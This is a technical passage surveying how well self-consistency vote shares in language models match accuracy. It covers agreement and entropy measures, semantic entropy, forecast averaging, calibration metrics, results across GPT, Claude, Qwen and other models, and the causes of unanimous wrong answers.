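Agreement ignores how the losing votes are spread. A 5–5 tie and a leader with five votes against five single votes both have an agreement of 50%, but the leader's position is much weaker in the tie. Researchers have proposed several alternatives:

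- The top-two gap is the winner's share minus the runner-up's.
- The entropy score of Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, is $1 + \frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_i \hat{p}_i \ln \hat{p}_i$, where $k$ is the number of different answers and $\hat{p}_i$ are their shares. It is near 1 when one answer dominates and 0 when all the answers seen are equally common.
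- The distinct-answer score is $1 - k/n$.
- The pairwise score multiplies together the winner's share of the votes in a contest with each other answer, so for 7–2–1 it is 7/9 × 7/8.

| Ten votes | Agreement | Top-two gap | Entropy score | Distinct-answer score | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
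| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The distinct-answer score is the same for a 9–1 vote as for a 5–5 tie. In *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) compared it with agreement on Mistral-7B. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. On GSM8K the two were nearly equal, at 0.186 and 0.185. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, the distinct-answer score did much worse, with 0.336 against 0.225, because the number of options limits how many different answers can appear. It also needed more than eight samples, while eight were enough for the other scores.

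Lyu and colleagues compared the other measures on nine reasoning datasets with 40 samples per question. Agreement did best for most models that had not been further trained on human feedback, including LLaMA-70B (0.154, against 0.165 for the gap and 0.182 for entropy). For GPT-4, the gap did best (0.114, against 0.116 for entropy and 0.119 for agreement). They recommend the gap as a default because it was never far from the best.

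The gap between the top two vote shares doesn't estimate a probability. It is zero in a 5–5 tie, although either answer may well be right. The gap can never be higher than the agreement, so it gives better confidence values mainly where agreement is too high. A user with labelled questions can correct agreement directly instead of using the gap.

Bahuguna looked for a way to decide which hard science questions are worth voting on, and found that neither agreement in a few samples nor the entropy of the next-token probabilities could pick out the ones on which voting would help.

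### Semantic entropy

The measures above need answers that a program can match. For free-form answers, semantic entropy relies on the grouping by meaning described earlier. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further:

1. Sample several responses. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
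2. Put two responses in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Estimate the probability $P(C_i)$ of each group $C_i$ and compute

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

The original version of semantic entropy calculates each group's probability from the token probabilities of its responses. The discrete version uses the group's vote share instead, so it works with models whose token probabilities aren't available, and it performed about as well. If the 7–2–1 vote were over meanings, its semantic entropy would be 0.80, compared with zero for a unanimous vote.

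Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, their measure, semantic entropy, was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy computed from exact wording rather than meaning, and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. Guessing would give 50%. They note that the method doesn't detect errors that the model makes consistently.

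Vague answers are hard to group. In one case, some responses gave the exact date of a television launch and others gave only the year. The program put them in separate groups and reported high uncertainty, although the responses didn't conflict. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that such measures rely on the strong assumption that every response belongs to exactly one group of equivalent meanings.

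Like the winner's share, semantic entropy is biased when there are few samples, and in the same direction, towards too much certainty. Ten samples can't give an entropy above ln 10 = 2.3, even if the model has 50 equally likely meanings and a true entropy of 3.9. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the bias against a reference value from 100 samples and reduced it with a Good–Turing correction. If $f_1$ of the $k$ groups contain a single response, the estimated number of groups, including unseen ones, is

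$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

The estimated number of groups is 3.3 for a 7–2–1 vote and 12 for a 5–1–1–1–1–1 vote. When every response is different, the formula divides by zero, so the method instead uses an estimate based on how strongly the responses imply one another. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, the correction cut the mean squared error of the entropy from 1.68 to 0.80. The estimated number of groups was also one of the best signals for spotting wrong answers, ahead of several more complicated methods. Counting distinct answers did very badly on multiple-choice questions, but it can work well on open-ended ones if the count allows for unseen answers.

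### Forecasts and other questions without a known answer

A good forecast of a future event is a probability, such as 70%. A program can get one from repeated samples in two ways. It can have each sample answer yes or no and use the share of yes votes as the forecast, or it can have each sample state a probability and average them.

Suppose five samples give probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90, which average 0.70. If each sample instead answered yes whenever its probability was above 50%, and no otherwise, the vote would be unanimous and the forecast would be 100%. The vote share reflects only the differences between samples and loses the uncertainty each would have stated. It would match the average only if samples answered yes as often as the probabilities they would have stated, and nothing ensures that they do. If the event really has a 70% chance, the expected Brier score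 is 0.21 for the average and 0.30 for the vote share.

Averaging stated probabilities also has a guarantee. For $K$ forecasts $p_k$ with average $\bar{p}$, and an outcome $o$ that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

$$(\bar{p} - o)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - o)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar{p})^2$$

The averaged forecast's Brier score is therefore the average score of the single forecasts minus their variance, so it can't be worse than that average. In the example, if the event happens, the single forecasts score 0.107 on average and the averaged forecast scores 0.090. This holds whether or not the forecasts are calibrated, but the averaged forecast can still score worse than the best single forecast, which nobody can identify in advance.

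*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that simply averaging independent forecasts did far better than a single forecast, and that small variations on the average added nothing meaningful. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which averages five runs per question, also tried averaging on the logit scale, by converting each $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, averaging, and converting back. This gives 0.72 in the example. The guarantee doesn't apply to logit averaging, which helped on one benchmark but didn't consistently beat the plain average.

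*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) averages each model's samples, then takes a weighted average over the models. It grades the result with a rescaled log score, which gives 0 points to a forecast of 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. Under a log score, a unanimous yes vote would receive an infinite penalty if the event didn't happen, so raw vote shares would need smoothing first. Smoothing with β = 0.5 turns five yes votes out of five into 92%.

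Yes/no votes may still be worth trying with a model whose stated probabilities are poor, for example because it gives 50% whenever it is uncertain. If each sample includes both an answer and a probability, the user can score both kinds of forecast once the outcomes are known, without drawing extra samples.

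## Measuring whether vote shares match real accuracy

Checking whether vote shares are calibrated requires questions with known answers. For example, a program could draw five samples for each of 100 such questions and group the questions by the winning answer's vote share.

| Winner's vote share | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 8 points |
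| 0.6 | 15 | 9 | 60% | 0 |

The majority vote is right on 75 of the 100 questions, but the winning answers have an average vote share of 0.89. Researchers summarise results like these in several ways, and each omits some information.

### The usual measures

A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its vote share. Calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it, and underconfident ones above it. In the example, the point for unanimous votes is 20 points below the diagonal, while the point for shares of 0.6 is on it. Small groups can miss the diagonal by chance. Even if shares of 0.8 were calibrated, a group of 25 questions would miss it by about 6 points on average, so the 8-point gap in the second row could easily be due to chance.

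Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group. With $N$ questions in groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc is a group's accuracy and conf its average vote share. In the example this is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.14.

With more samples, vote shares can take more values, and researchers usually sort them into about ten equal ranges. Overconfidence on some questions can then cancel underconfidence on others in the same range. If half the questions in a range have a share of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a share of 0.8 and are right 90% of the time, the range looks perfectly calibrated. ECE also ignores whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a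 program that gives every answer a confidence of 75% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence values don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, penalises both faults. In the example it is 0.208. When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{0.0256} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\mathrm{acc}_m - \overline{\mathrm{acc}})^2}_{0.0051} \;+\; \underbrace{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\mathrm{acc}})}_{0.1875}$$

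Here $w_m$ is the fraction of questions in group $m$ and $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the overall accuracy. The first part is miscalibration, the second is the benefit of telling easy questions from hard ones, and the third depends only on how often the model is right. Giving every question a confidence of 75% scores 0.1875, so these vote shares do worse than a forecast that uses no information about individual questions. Because of the third part, Brier scores aren't directly comparable between models or benchmarks with different accuracies.

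AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 75 × 25 = 1,875 such pairs. The right answer has the higher share in 732 of them, and 756 are ties, so the AUROC is (732 + 378)/1,875 = 0.59. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give 0.5. AUROC can't detect miscalibration, because halving every vote share wouldn't change it.

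A risk–coverage curve shows how a system's error rate changes as it answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Coverage is the fraction of questions answered, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Answering only the unanimous questions gives a coverage of 60% and a risk of 20%. Adding the group with the next-highest vote share gives 85% and 22%, and answering everything gives 100% and 25%. No threshold on the vote share gets the error rate below 20%, so thresholding cannot meet a 5% error target. The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, where lower is better, but it depends heavily on overall accuracy.

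### The winning answer and the whole distribution

These calculations concern only the winning answer. The other answers' vote shares also matter for estimating how likely the runner-up is to be correct, or for making a list of answers that probably includes the right one.

If the 60 unanimous questions each have four options, 180 options receive a vote share of zero. If the shares were calibrated, none of those options would be correct, but 12 are. Pooling all the options and grouping them by share is a simple way to check whether the losing answers' shares are calibrated.

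Singer and colleagues use a stricter definition of calibration. Among all questions with the same complete set of vote shares, each option must be correct at a rate equal to its share. This guarantees that the winner is calibrated, but the reverse isn't true. The stricter definition is very hard to test because five votes can fall on four labelled options in 56 ways, and ten votes in 286, so even several hundred questions leave only a few examples of most patterns. Most published results therefore cover only the winner.

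### Results from older models

The original self-consistency experiment found that accuracy rises with agreement, but vote shares can still differ greatly from actual accuracy. Lyu and colleagues found that Brier scores for agreement, where lower is better, improved with LLaMA model size, from 0.232 at 7 billion parameters to 0.204 at 13 billion and 0.154 at 70 billion. Writing out reasoning before the answer improved the score for every model except the smallest LLaMA. In a test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score improved sharply over the first few samples and levelled off after 15 to 20.

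They also found that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made calibration worse. The Brier score was 0.183 for Mistral-7B and 0.216 for its instruction-tuned version. This is only one pair of models, and Brier scores also depend on accuracy. The 2024 study of mathematics problems by Wang and colleagues gives the ECE of vote shares for two such pairs:

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MathQA, base | MathQA, tuned |
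|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.173 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.035 |

Tuning made calibration slightly worse in the smaller model and much better in the larger one. Different sampling settings may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Wang and colleagues sampled tuned models at a temperature of 1.0 and base models at 0.6, while Lyu and colleagues used 0.4 for both. A low temperature makes samples agree more, which worsens calibration in a model whose answers already agree too much.

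### GPT-4.1 on hard questions

A much larger test found that vote shares matched accuracy less closely. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate computer science assignment. They drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1.0, using questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. The table shows the GPQA results.

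| Model | Average agreement | Voted accuracy | ECE | Brier | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Error rate among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 50% of answers | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 77% | 48% |

In each row, the ECE is almost exactly the average agreement minus the accuracy, so the vote shares are too high nearly everywhere. GPT-4.1 is the most consistent of the three models and has the worst calibration. Keeping only its answers with agreement of 0.8 or more lowers the error rate only from 52% to 48%. Giving every answer a confidence of 48%, the model's overall accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.42 for the vote shares.

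Ding also measured the Spearman correlation between agreement and whether the vote was right, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Spearman correlation compares rankings, with 0 meaning no relationship. But it can't reach 1 when one of the two quantities is just right or wrong. With accuracy $a$ and correlation $\rho$, the corresponding AUROC satisfies

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac12 + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,a(1-a)}}$$

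with equality when no two questions have the same agreement. GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.20 on GPQA therefore corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.62. The highest correlation, 0.59 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, corresponds to at most 0.87, which would be a useful signal. Agreement ranked answers better on AIME than on GPQA for every model, although GPT-4.1's AIME shares were also far too high, at 46% on average for an accuracy of 17%.

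The 48% error rate comes from prompts that didn't ask for a chain of thought. Only GPT-4.1 mini was also tested with prompts that did, and in that paired comparison its error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%. The full-size model might have improved too, so its 48% is weak evidence about voting over written reasoning. The students also wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 GPQA questions, with recorded versions and 20 samples per question for each model. Both models answered 48% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement, at 0.89 against 0.82. Its ECE was also higher, at 0.41 against 0.34, but that difference could be due to chance in such a small test.

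### Newer models and reasoning models

Ding ran a small check on three Claude models, drawing ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with an average agreement of 0.94, but it was right 58% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time and was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.24. When agreement was 0.8 or more, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%.

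These accuracies are surprisingly low, given that Epoch AI considers tests of this kind nearly saturated. Ding asked for direct answers and couldn't control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning. A five-point gap in accuracy is only two or three of the 48 questions. The check suggests that overconfident agreement persists in newer models, but it doesn't reliably estimate how large the problem is in normal use.

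Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off to isolate the effect of reasoning, using eight samples per question. The table gives the AUROC of agreement.

| Model | MATH-500, reasoning on | MATH-500, off | Other four benchmarks, on | Other four benchmarks, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.956 | 0.830 | 0.893 |

Agreement separates right from wrong answers well on MATH-500 and less well elsewhere. Turning reasoning on makes the separation somewhat worse overall, probably in part because a reasoning model's wrong samples tend to give the same wrong answer. However, reasoning off was ahead on only three of the five benchmarks taken separately. Althoubi describes GPQA as a win for reasoning off, but the published AUROCs are practically tied, at 0.742 with reasoning and 0.735 without for the 8B model, and 0.773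 and 0.772 for the 32B model. The clearest loss was on MMLU-Pro, where the 8B model's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.723 with reasoning on.

### The guessing ceiling

A model can pick the right option by luck, and a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. This limits how well any signal from the model's own output can do on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi derives the limit by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options:

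1. Let $a$ be the accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. If the model knows a fraction $K$ of the answers, then $a = K + (1-K)c$, so $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$.
2. A fraction $K/a$ of the right answers come from knowledge. The best possible signal ranks all of these above every wrong answer.
3. The other right answers, a fraction $(1-K)c/a$, are lucky guesses. No signal can do better than chance at ranking them against wrong guesses, so they count as half.

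The highest possible AUROC is therefore

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its readable answers on GPQA. If it guessed at random among the four choices whenever it didn't know the answer, it would know 18.1% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC would then be 0.735. Its AUROC for agreement was 0.605, which looks close to useless against a maximum of 1 but less so against 0.735.

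| Model on GPQA | Accuracy | AUROC of agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.6% | 0.605 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 50.8% | 0.735 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 62.9% | 0.742 | 0.902 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 61.3% | 0.800 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 69.5% | 0.773 | 0.927 |

For all eight models, on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was at least 0.094 below the ceiling. The ceilings on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, were all 0.98 or higher, so guessing explains very little of the shortfall there.

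The ceiling is approximate. If a model can rule out two options and guesses between the others, it knows fewer answers than the formula assumes, and the true ceiling is lower. If a tempting wrong option makes the model do worse than chance on questions it can't answer, it must know the answers to more of the other questions to reach the same accuracy, and the true ceiling is higher. Questions written to mislead could easily have that effect.

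### When vote shares are too low

Vote shares can also understate accuracy. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined four open-weight models with five kinds of prompt and took the most common answer. It tested independent votes and four arrangements in which models saw some of the others' answers first. Vote shares mostly understated the accuracy of the winning answers on TriviaQA and GSM8K. They mostly overstated it on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions can lead models to the same wrong answer.

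The mix of different models in these panels probably matters a great deal. When weak models get an arithmetic problem wrong, their votes scatter, so the winning answer is usually right even though its share is modest. Singer and colleagues also found that majority vote shares were typically too low across 39 datasets labelled by human workers, with an average ECE of 0.12. Repeated samples from one model lack this variety of voters, so a user shouldn't expect the same underconfidence.

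A single model can also be underconfident. The AIME results for Datarus-R1-14B, where voting raised accuracy by 23 points, are probably one example. Subtracting a fixed amount from every vote share would make some of them worse, so the direction of the error has to be measured for each kind of question.

### Medical questions

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly cause serious harm if a doctor acted on them. Each model answered every question repeatedly, and its confidence was a score based on the entropy of its answers, with 100% meaning that all its answers agreed.

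Without any reference material, the models were right 73.5% of the time on average, with an average confidence of 92.9%. Confidence averaged 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on potentially harmful ones, so a confidence threshold would separate the two poorly. Potentially harmful errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and two thirds of them had a confidence of at least 80%.

When the prompt included a short explanation by a clinician who knew the correct answer, accuracy rose to 94.1% and potentially harmful errors fell to 2.6%. The remaining harmful errors still had an average confidence of 85.4%, so they were not much easier to spot.

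Wind and colleagues also ran majority voting on eight of the models, mostly with 20 samples per question. Without reference material, voting was 80.0% accurate, compared with 79.3% for greedy decoding, and its average confidence, measured by the entropy score, was 96.7%. Raw vote shares would probably have been higher. If the entropy score is scaled to the number of options, a 19–1 vote on a four-option question scores 86%, while the winner's share is 95%.

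The test has only 200 questions, and choosing between written options is easier than reading a scan as a radiologist does. But the test was run on many models, and they showed a similar pattern. Across models and test conditions, each extra point of accuracy went with 0.4 points more confidence in wrong answers.

### Vote shares against other confidence signals

The main alternatives are to ask the model for a confidence, such as 80%, or to ask it whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to "True", often written P(True). Lyu and colleagues compared agreement over 40 samples with both, and with the average probability of the tokens in the text. Lower Brier scores are better, and a dash marks a comparison they didn't run.

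| Model | Agreement | Stated percentage | P(True), best version | Text probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.249 | 0.179 | 0.209 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.273 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.181 | – | – |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | – | – | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | – | – | 0.324 |

Agreement among samples did better than a stated percentage every time, though generating 40 samples takes far more compute. Wang and colleagues, using 16 samples, also found that vote shares usually did better than P(True). An exception was the base version of Mixtral-8×7B on GSM8K, where P(True) had a lower ECE than vote shares (0.070 against 0.173) but a worse Brier score (0.201 against 0.156). The P(True) values fell in a few narrow ranges, which can give a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones.

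The lead mostly disappears on harder questions. Ding compared the signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, averaging ten stated confidences per question.

| Signal | Correlation with being right | AURC (lower is better) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average of their ranks | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

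With only 50 questions, all of these differences could be due to chance. The program could read a stated confidence on only 39 of the 50, and those were probably easier questions, which helps explain the low AURC. The combination's ECE of 0.13 is less impressive than it looks because, if the ranks run from 0 to 1, they average one half whatever the model does. GPT-4.1 mini gets about half of GPQA questions right, so the combination's average confidence would then match the overall accuracy by construction. On AIME, the program could read only 3 of 50 stated confidences.

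The best signal can also depend on the subject. Huang and colleagues had another model act as a judge, reading all the panel's answers and estimating the probability that the winning answer was correct. The table shows averages over their five panel arrangements.

| Benchmark | Vote share, ECE | Judge, ECE | Vote share, AUROC | Judge, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
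| TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The judge ranked answers better than vote shares did on the two sets of factual questions, but vote shares were much better on arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, the judge's stated probabilities were much further from the truth than the vote shares were, despite its better ranking. The judge could therefore help someone choose which TruthfulQA answers to review, but its probabilities would need adjustment before use.

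A signal from a single sample takes the least compute. Althoubi found that output length helped identify wrong answers in open-ended mathematics, because models tend to write more on problems they get wrong. On MATH-500, its AUROC ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, it was 0.868, compared with 0.918 for agreement among eight samples. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.521, barely better than guessing, to 0.798. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" seemed to work for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

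None of these comparisons gives every method the same amount of computation. A user who is already voting can have each sample state a confidence too, with almost no extra computation, and compare stated confidence with vote share on labelled questions. P(True) adds one short call, although the model must read the question and answer again. A user who isn't voting should first check whether output length or a single P(True) call estimates confidence well enough. The published results don't show that drawing several extra samples for confidence alone is worth the added computation.

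### How to read a reported result

The answer format affects almost every measure. A 60% share on a yes-or-no question is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, while a 60% share on an AIME problem, with a thousand possible answers, means that most of the independent lines of reasoning reached the same number. A threshold chosen on one format shouldn't be reused on another. AUROC figures from multiple-choice tests should be reported with the ceiling that guessing places on them, or at least with the accuracy and number of options needed to calculate it.

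The mix of easy and hard questions can matter even more. Suppose a model has a vote share of 0.6 on each of 50 hard questions and gets half of them right. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Adding 50 easy questions that it answers correctly with a share of 1.0 raises the AUROC to 0.83, although the shares still don't separate right from wrong answers on the hard questions. Users mostly need help with the hard questions, so an AUROC from a broad benchmark can overstate how useful vote shares will be to them.

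A calibration test should use the same number of samples and the same temperature as the deployed system. Drawing few samples inflates the winning answer's vote share, so an ECE measured with 40 samples doesn't apply to a system that draws five. The test should also score the voted answer, which is what the user receives, rather than a random sample. For GPT-4.1 nano on GPQA, Ding found that agreement had a correlation of 0.21 with whether the vote was right, but only 0.12 with the fraction of samples that were right.

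Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the test. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got the same six of 46 GPQA questions wrong. On at least one of them, every model chose option D but the answer key lists B. If a few percent of the keys are wrong, unanimous votes can't be marked right 100% of the time, and this matters more as models approach perfect scores.

High accuracy can also hide the problem. In Ku's LSAT test, GPT-5's vote was right on 99.0% of the 1,037 questions and unanimous on 92.8%. Even if every other question had a 4–1 vote, the average winning share would be 98.6%, so the shares were slightly too low on average. That looks excellent by ECE, but the leading models' mistakes were mostly unanimous. If 8 of GPT-5's 10 mistakes were unanimous, someone who reviewed all 75 questions with any disagreement would catch only two mistakes. For a very accurate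 model, the fraction of its errors that are unanimous is more informative than the ECE.

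## Why samples agree on wrong answers

Even independent samples will usually agree on a wrong answer if the model puts most of its probability on that answer. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten independent samples will all give it about 60% of the time. The cause is whatever makes the model prefer that answer.

On multiple-choice questions, the wrong answer that samples agree on is often a tempting option. Test writers choose options that look right to someone who has made a common mistake, and these attract models too. Althoubi found that when Qwen3-8B answered without its reasoning mode, two wrong samples on the same question matched 65% of the time on GPQA and 60% on MMLU-Pro. Random picks among the wrong options would match 33% of the time on GPQA and 11% on MMLU-Pro.

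A model can also misread a question the same way in every chain. Suppose a shirt costs 20 dollars after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price. The answer is 25, but a model that adds 20% back to the sale price gets 24. One sample may compute 20 × 1.2, another may add 4 to 20, and a third may set up an equation, but all three get 24. Repeated sampling catches arithmetic slips but not a misunderstanding that the samples share. Ku read nine LSAT questions on which a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer was wrong even though at least one sample was correct. Most samples made similar reasoning errors, while the one or two correct ones examined each option more carefully.

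Two further causes are a habit of choosing or avoiding a certain option position, and training that concentrates probability on one line of reasoning.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how common unanimous errors are in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). For each question, they took the greedy answer and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

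In tests of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, where the samples disagree. The number of self-consistent errors, where every sample gives the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the mistakes as models get larger.

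They also tested whether existing methods could tell these errors from correct answers. The table gives their AUROC figures, averaged over four models and both sets of questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Text probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.91 | 0.81 |
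| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because it measures whether samples agree, and Tan and colleagues selected errors on which they did. It falls below chance because correct answers sometimes vary in meaning and these errors almost never do. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't rely on agreement and still lost 0.08 to 0.19.

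The probability of the final answer doesn't expose the problem either. Bahuguna looked at samples from Qwen2.5-7B that disagreed with the winning answer on a GPQA question. In the median case, the model rated the letter it wrote more than 700 million times as probable as the next-best letter. The reasoning had already settled the answer by that point, so minority samples looked as certain as majority ones.

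Tan and colleagues suggest that samples may agree on wrong answers because of common misconceptions in the training data or biases from fine-tuning on example responses, but they do not establish the cause.

### A fixed preference for each question is enough

If samples agree on a wrong answer more than expected, it is tempting to conclude that they are somehow correlated. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement needs such an explanation. They used questions with several runs, where each run is a separate vote of 32 or 50 samples:

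1. Set aside one run whose vote was wrong.
2. From the question's other runs, calculate how often the model was right and how its wrong votes split among the wrong answers.
3. Simulate 100,000 votes by drawing each sample independently with those frequencies, and keep the simulated votes that come out wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated wrong votes by the average agreement in the real ones.

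A result of 100% means independent samples with a fixed preference for each question would agree on wrong answers as much as the real samples did. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation that spread the wrong votes evenly among the wrong answers.

| Models and benchmark | Wrong votes spread evenly | Fixed preference per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family, GPQA | 43–55% | 81–93% |
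| GPT-4.1 family, AIME | 34–44% | 59–78% |
| Five open-weight models, GPQA | 45–64% | 100–101% |
| Five open-weight models, AIME | 43–67% | 101–106% |

The fixed preference reproduces most of the agreement for GPT-4.1 and all of it for the open-weight models. The result for the open-weight models is nearly guaranteed, because repeated samples from one prompt under fixed settings are independent. Zhang and colleagues confirmed by simulation that the figures slightly above 100% come from estimating each preference from only three runs.

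The gap for GPT-4.1 could come from how the data were collected. Ding gathered these runs from students, who each wrote their own prompts. Suppose half of the prompts lead the model to answer 17 in 80% of samples, and the other half lead it to answer 23 in 80%, with both answers wrong. Every student's vote then has 80% agreement. Pooling all the students' samples gives each answer a 40% share, and simulated votes of 50 samples from that mixture average only about 45% agreement. The simulation would reproduce 56% of the real agreement, even though no sample had influenced another.

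Zhang and colleagues checked this by letting the preference vary from run to run. The simulated agreement on AIME was then 1.4 to 2.1 times as high as the real agreement, so differences between runs are more than enough to account for the gap. The gap also doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is fundamentally different from open-weight models, because all the GPT-4.1 data came from the students and all the open-weight data from the controlled runs. The cause of a fixed preference is also unclear, since it could come from the training data, the wording, the order of the options, or the question's real difficulty.

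### The order of the options

Ding tested the effect of option order on 48 GPQA questions, chosen so that each letter was correct 12 times. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The majority vote's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The same option won in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was listed there, compared with 25% for an even split.

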